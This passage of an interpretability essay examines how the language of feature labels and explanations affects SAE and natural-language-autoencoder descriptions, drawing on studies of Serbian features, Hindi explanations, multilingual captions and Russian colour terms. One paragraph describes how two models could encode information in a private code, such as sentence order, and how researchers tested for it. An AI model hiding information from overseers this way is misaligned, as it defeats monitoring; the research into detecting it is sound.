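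The explainer's input would also have to include relevant passages that don't activate the feature. Ten Serbian passages that activate the "political leaders" feature would look the same whether it activates on all Serbian passages about political leaders or only two thirds of them. Pairing a passage that activates the feature with a translation that doesn't would show the failure, but a two-word label would be too short to describe it.

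A short label such as "hand or arm" can describe a boundary of meaning, so this remedy is more promising for such boundaries than for unreliable features.

A flag suits unreliable features better, because it can be a number beside the label and needs no explainer. For "political leaders", it might show how often the feature fires on matching sentences in English, Russian and each Serbian script. Getting enough sentences is difficult. Karne's pool at layer 53 has 1,392 pairs for 555 features, or about 2.5 per feature. That is plenty for an average over all the features but too few to judge any one of them.

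To estimate a miss rate of around 35% with a standard error of 5 points, researchers would need about 91 sentences for each feature (√(0.35 × 0.65 / 91) = 0.05). For a feature that fires on one sentence in 1,000, they would have to search about 91,000 translated sentences, far more than FLORES+ contains.

A more practical approach is to translate passages that already activate the feature. Sin and colleagues did this to produce about six million phrases, but they took only a few words around the most active token, and such fragments are hard to translate. They also warn about translation errors, especially in languages with little training text. A flag would be most useful in those languages, but any mistranslation could be mistaken for a miss.

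The flag should also show how often the feature fails to activate on English paraphrases. At layer 16, features failed to activate on 15% of the English paraphrases and 21% of the sentences in Serbian Latin, so most of the unreliability there was not specific to Serbian. Choosing passages that activate a feature in English gives English an advantage, so some of the source passages should be in the other languages.

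Sin and colleagues instead fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B so that its activations on translated phrases moved closer to those on the English originals. Activations rose substantially in every language, although scores on standard tests improved only slightly. English labels might well fit the fine-tuned model better. But that wouldn't help anyone understand the original model, and the fine-tuning could remove differences that labels in other languages might reveal. For example, if the training data included both *goluboy* and *siniy* as translations of "blue", the fine-tuning would push the activations on both words towards those on the English word.

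## What changes when a description is written in another language

Karne changed the language of the sentences and kept the labels in English. Other researchers have changed the language of the description instead. They studied related tasks rather than descriptions of SAE features, having models describe activations, explain decisions, caption images and name colours.

A label in another language could improve on an English one by containing more information, covering a different range of things, or resting on better evidence. Suppose a feature fires on light blue things and its label is "blue". Adding "often in descriptions of the sky" gives more information, but a reader would still expect the feature to fire on navy uniforms. Replacing "blue" with the Russian *goluboy* (light blue) narrows the range so that it excludes navy. An explainer that attended to the right words in each passage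 would have better evidence, though it might still write "blue".

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The experiment closest to feature labelling uses natural language autoencoders. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder compresses a model's activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a description in ordinary text instead of a list of active features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

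It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation vector *h*, from one token at one layer, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads the description, without access to *h*, and produces a vector *ĥ*.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

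The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how well this works:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. If predicting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for the Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

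This objective doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two models could develop a private code, for instance by using sentence order to carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by rewriting finished descriptions and measuring the FVE again. The FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, but it fell substantially when they cut them to two or three sentences.

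So the reconstructor relies mostly on meaning, not on English words in particular. A French translation of an English description seems to be nearly as informative about the activation, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish labels in several languages. But the test can't show whether describing the activation in French from the start would have been better, because the translator saw only the English text. If the verbalizer wrote "blue" for an activation on *goluboy*, the translator would write *bleu*, and the description would still omit the shade.

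French was also an easy test, because it shares a lot of vocabulary with English and, like English, has one basic word for blue. Translating the descriptions into Russian or Chinese would be a harder test of whether the reconstructor depends on English.

A description can also lose fine distinctions with only a small drop in FVE. Suppose the difference between light and dark blue accounts for 0.1% of the variation in a model's activations. A description that always got the shade right would score at most 0.001 higher than one that never mentioned it, say 0.701 instead of 0.700.

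English influenced the models before the main training began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize short texts in English and fine-tuned both models on the summaries, because some runs without this step produced garbled descriptions. They acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries persisted throughout training, and their language probably did too.

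A better experiment would begin training one autoencoder on Russian summaries and two on English ones, then compare all three on sentences about light blue and dark blue things. Researchers could check whether each rebuilt activation is closer to the original or to the activation for the other shade. The experiment should be affordable, since the training code is public and the main stage of training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

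Editing existing descriptions would take even less work. In a description of an unfinished couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted the related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When they made this change large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". Researchers could similarly write *goluboy* in one copy of a description and *siniy* (dark blue) in another. If the two reconstructions were almost identical, the reconstructor would not be using the distinction.

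These descriptions still differ from feature labels, because a description covers whatever the model represents at one token, while a label covers one feature across many texts. The descriptions also contain a lot of false detail. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's output included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Its claims about general themes were more reliable than its specific ones, so a detail such as a shade of blue is the least trustworthy kind.

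English descriptions can still capture a lot about other languages. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This helped the researchers find faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses were still in the original language.

### Explaining a decision in Hindi or in English

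The Hindi result mentioned earlier is from a larger experiment on whether the language of an explanation affects its content. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B generated explanations of their answers about texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, either in the language of the text or in English. English texts with English explanations served as a reference. The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether a passage supports a claim, and whether a post is hate speech.

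For each text, the model gave an answer, quoted one to three pieces of the text as evidence and wrote a short explanation. It had to copy the quotations in the original language even when it explained itself in English, so the researchers could compare them directly. They used three measures:

- Span agreement is the overlap between the model's evidence and the evidence that people had identified. It stands in for plausibility, and it had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of how convincing the explanations were.
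- Comprehensiveness is the share of texts for which hiding the quoted evidence changes the model's answer.
- Sufficiency is the share of texts for which the answer stays the same when the model sees only the quoted evidence.

These are the results for Qwen on Hindi text:

| Task | Language of explanation | Span agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Hindi | 0.417 | 0.719 | 0.253 |
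| | English | 0.467 | 0.461 | 0.387 |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Hindi | 0.197 | 0.579 | 0.334 |
| | English | 0.243 | 0.101 | 0.612 |
| Is the post hate speech? | Hindi | 0.354 | 0.616 | 0.312 |
| | English | 0.290 | 0.567 | 0.361 |

Switching to English explanations lowered comprehensiveness in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, by an average of about 21 percentage points for Qwen and 8 for Llama. Sufficiency rose in all 24. Span agreement rose in 16, mostly in the two tasks that did not involve hate speech. *Lost in Interpretation* presents this as a trade-off in which English explanations often look more plausible but cite evidence that matters less to the decision. It recommends checking explanations in the language of the text and treating English ones as summaries.

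One of its examples is a Chinese post that calls a group "trash" and uses a slur for them. When Llama explained its answer in Chinese, it quoted the slur, and hiding the quoted text changed the answer from hate speech to offensive. When it explained the same answer in English, it left out the slur and quoted the more general hostility around it, and hiding that text didn't change the answer. An explainer would make a similar mistake if it read passages about summer skies and labelled them "blue".

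The numbers have another possible explanation, though. In all 24 combinations, the model changed its answer less often with English explanations, whichever part of the text the researchers hid. In the first task in the table, a sufficiency of 0.253 means that hiding everything except the evidence changed the answer in 74.7% of cases. With English explanations, this fell to 61.3%. Hiding the evidence changed the answer in 71.9% of cases, which fell to 46.1% with English explanations.

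If the models gave their new answers under the same instruction about language, asking for English may have made their answers more stable without making the quotations any worse. Hiding randomly chosen words in both conditions would help to separate these explanations. Until someone does that, I would treat the loss of faithfulness as plausible but unproven.

The texts were also machine translations of English datasets, so they are unlikely to contain many distinctions that Hindi or Chinese writers make and English writers don't. Those distinctions matter most for feature boundaries.

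The scores hardly changed when the models wrote the explanation before choosing the quotations, so the instruction to use English seems to matter even before the model has written any English. If this also holds for labelling features, an explainer given the same 40 passages could pick out different details depending on the language it is told to write in.

### Captions in seven languages

People who describe the same picture in different languages mention different things. Ye, Santy and colleagues measured this in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023), using English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean captions of 3,600 photographs. They translated every caption into English with GPT-4, then used another model to extract the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. "A cat on a blue chair", for example, has two objects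 (cat and chair), one attribute (blue) and one relation (on).

They then pooled the captions of each photograph into sets, either all in one language or in three different languages, and counted the distinct items in each set. They did the same for captions by two captioning systems, LLaVA and Google's Vertex API. In a small follow-up, ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan captioned 30 images. These are the gains from using more than one language:

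| Comparison | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by people, three languages against one | 46.0% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| Captions by models, three languages against one | 21.9% | 18.8% | 20.1% |
| Follow-up, English and Japanese against English only | 8.4% | 7.7% | 6.5% |

Both kinds of set contain the same number of captions by definition, and for LLaVA this means three against three. The multilingual sets therefore did not name more things just because they were larger. (The figures for people would be too high if some photographs had fewer than three captions in a language.)

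The gain depends heavily on the comparison. The 46.0% figure is an average over many combinations of languages. Human-written captions in English, French and Chinese together named about 31% more objects than captions in just one of those languages did on average.

The measured benefit of mixing languages also depends on the language of the baseline. Three English captions by LLaVA mentioned, on average, 2.86 of the objects that people had annotated in an image. One caption each in English, French and Chinese mentioned 3.71, but three French captions mentioned 3.55. Switching from English to French would have produced most of the improvement without mixing languages.

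The 20.1% gain in attributes is probably an underestimate. It uses an average of 1.98 attributes for Vertex's single-language sets, but none of the seven languages scores above 1.86. With the average of the seven listed figures (1.69), the combined gain for the two systems would be about 30%.

Ye and colleagues also found that sets of English captions by three different models named slightly more than sets by one model in three languages, including about 8% more objects. They take this as evidence that the variety between languages is substantial. But it also means that, for labelling, several explainers writing in English might work as well as one explainer writing in several languages.

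#### Finer categories or different objects?

Most of the extra content in the multilingual sets consisted of background objects and parts of larger objects, such as the Ctrl key on a keyboard. The sets also included more details about perspective, colour and size. In one picture from the follow-up, a cat lies on a chair next to a cushion with an owl on it. All three published Japanese captions mention the owl, and none of the English ones do. The Japanese speakers noticed another object rather than dividing cats or cushions into finer categories.

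The method would have missed many finer categories. GPT-4 might translate Russian *siniy* (dark blue) as "blue", and the researchers merged concepts that seemed similar, preferring to merge when in doubt. They could count only differences that remained after translation into English. The results therefore fit the hypothesis that people writing in English leave out things that English can express, but provide no evidence about things it can't express.

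The differences were also small for any single caption. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the original language of a translated caption, and it was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. They argue from this that the translations left few traces of the original grammar. But the classifier should also have done better if speakers of different languages strongly tended to mention different things.

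Explainers may behave like these captioners. An explainer writing in Japanese might mention the setting of the passages that activate a feature, while one writing in English mentions only the main object. This difference would help researchers decide what else to test, even if neither explainer correctly identifies exactly which passages activate the feature.

### Naming colours

Colour naming comes closer to testing a boundary, because a model that answers in Russian has to choose between two basic words for blue. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-4, which is now an old model. GPT-4 first listed 15 basic colour names in English or Russian. The researchers then gave it 330 colours as hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on a screen, and asked ten times per colour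 which name on the list fitted best. For comparison, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers chose names for coloured squares from the same lists.

These are the numbers of colours for which each Russian word was the most common choice:

| | *Siniy* (dark blue) | *Goluboy* (light blue) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 | 33 |
| Russian speakers | 29 | 26 |

GPT-4 divided the blues in two, as Russian speakers do, but *goluboy* (light blue) made up about 65% of its blues, compared with 47% of the speakers' blues. Across all the colours, its agreement with people was 0.54 in Russian and 0.59 in English, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

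Choosing a colour name from a list is quite similar to writing a one-word label. With the Russian list, GPT-4 had to choose between separate words for light and dark blue, and it could do so fairly well from a hex code. The results also show that a label in Russian can use the right two categories and still put the border between them in the wrong place. However, Marjieh and colleagues measured only GPT-4's answers, so their results don't establish whether it had separate features for the two blues, or had one and drew the distinction only because the list included both words.

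More recent results come from vision-language models, which take images as input. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed 957 colours to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and let them answer freely in ten languages. For each language, they counted the colour names that every model used:

| Language | Shared colour names |
|---|---|
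| Chinese | 22 |
| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
| Russian | 8 |
| Italian, Portuguese | 7 each |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 each |

Spanish has about twice as many shared names as French, Italian or Portuguese, although all four are Romance languages. Gomez-Villa and colleagues conclude that training data matters more than language family. That seems likely, given that Chinese and English have so many more shared names than the other languages, but the conclusion is based on these counts rather than on the amount of text in each language.

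The counts are also a poor guide to which colour names the models can produce, because a single model that handles a language badly can remove a word from that language's list. The French list doesn't include *vert* ("green"), even though it was the colour the models named most often in French. And counting colour names doesn't show where the boundaries between them are.

The English results may be more useful for thinking about labels. The model GLM-4.1V called a wide range of shades "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". InternVL3's wording also varied with the object. It used words such as "light" and "dark" in about 54% of its answers about coloured sofas but 6.4% of those about coloured cubes.

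Models differ greatly in how often they mention the shade of blue, even when they all write in English, and a single model's rate can vary just as much between objects. If a Russian label does better than a short English label written by GLM-4.1V, this might only show that GLM-4.1V leaves out shades. A fair test would compare the Russian label with English labels from an explainer that tends to write "light blue" and "dark blue".

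### Combining labels from two languages

Of the three possible improvements, a different boundary matters most for a label like "blue". GPT-4's colour names are the only direct sign of a different boundary in these experiments. Better evidence could help indirectly, because an explainer that detected something pale in every passage could produce the label "light blue" in English.

Extra content is the best supported of the three, but it is less useful for labels than for captions. Combining captions of a photograph can only add to what readers know about it, because everything the captions correctly mention is in the photograph. But a label has to identify what a feature's passages have in common, so combining several labels can produce a worse one.

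Consider the two invented features from earlier, one for light blue things and one for hands and arms, with labels in English and Russian. Each test again has 50 active and 50 inactive passages, and the inactive ones for the first feature are all about dark blue things. A scorer could accept a passage if it fits either label, or only if it fits both:

| Feature | Labels | Accuracy, either label | Accuracy, both labels |
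|---|---|---|---|
| Light blue things | "Blue" and *goluboy* | 50% | 100% |
| Hands and arms | "Hand" and *ruka* (hand or arm) | 100% | 75% |

No fixed rule for combining the labels works for both features. Accepting either label repeats the English label's mistake for the light blue feature, while requiring both excludes arms for the other feature. The scorer can't tell from the labels' wording which rule to use. The only way to find out is to check the feature's activity on passages where the labels disagree, such as one about a navy uniform or a broken arm.
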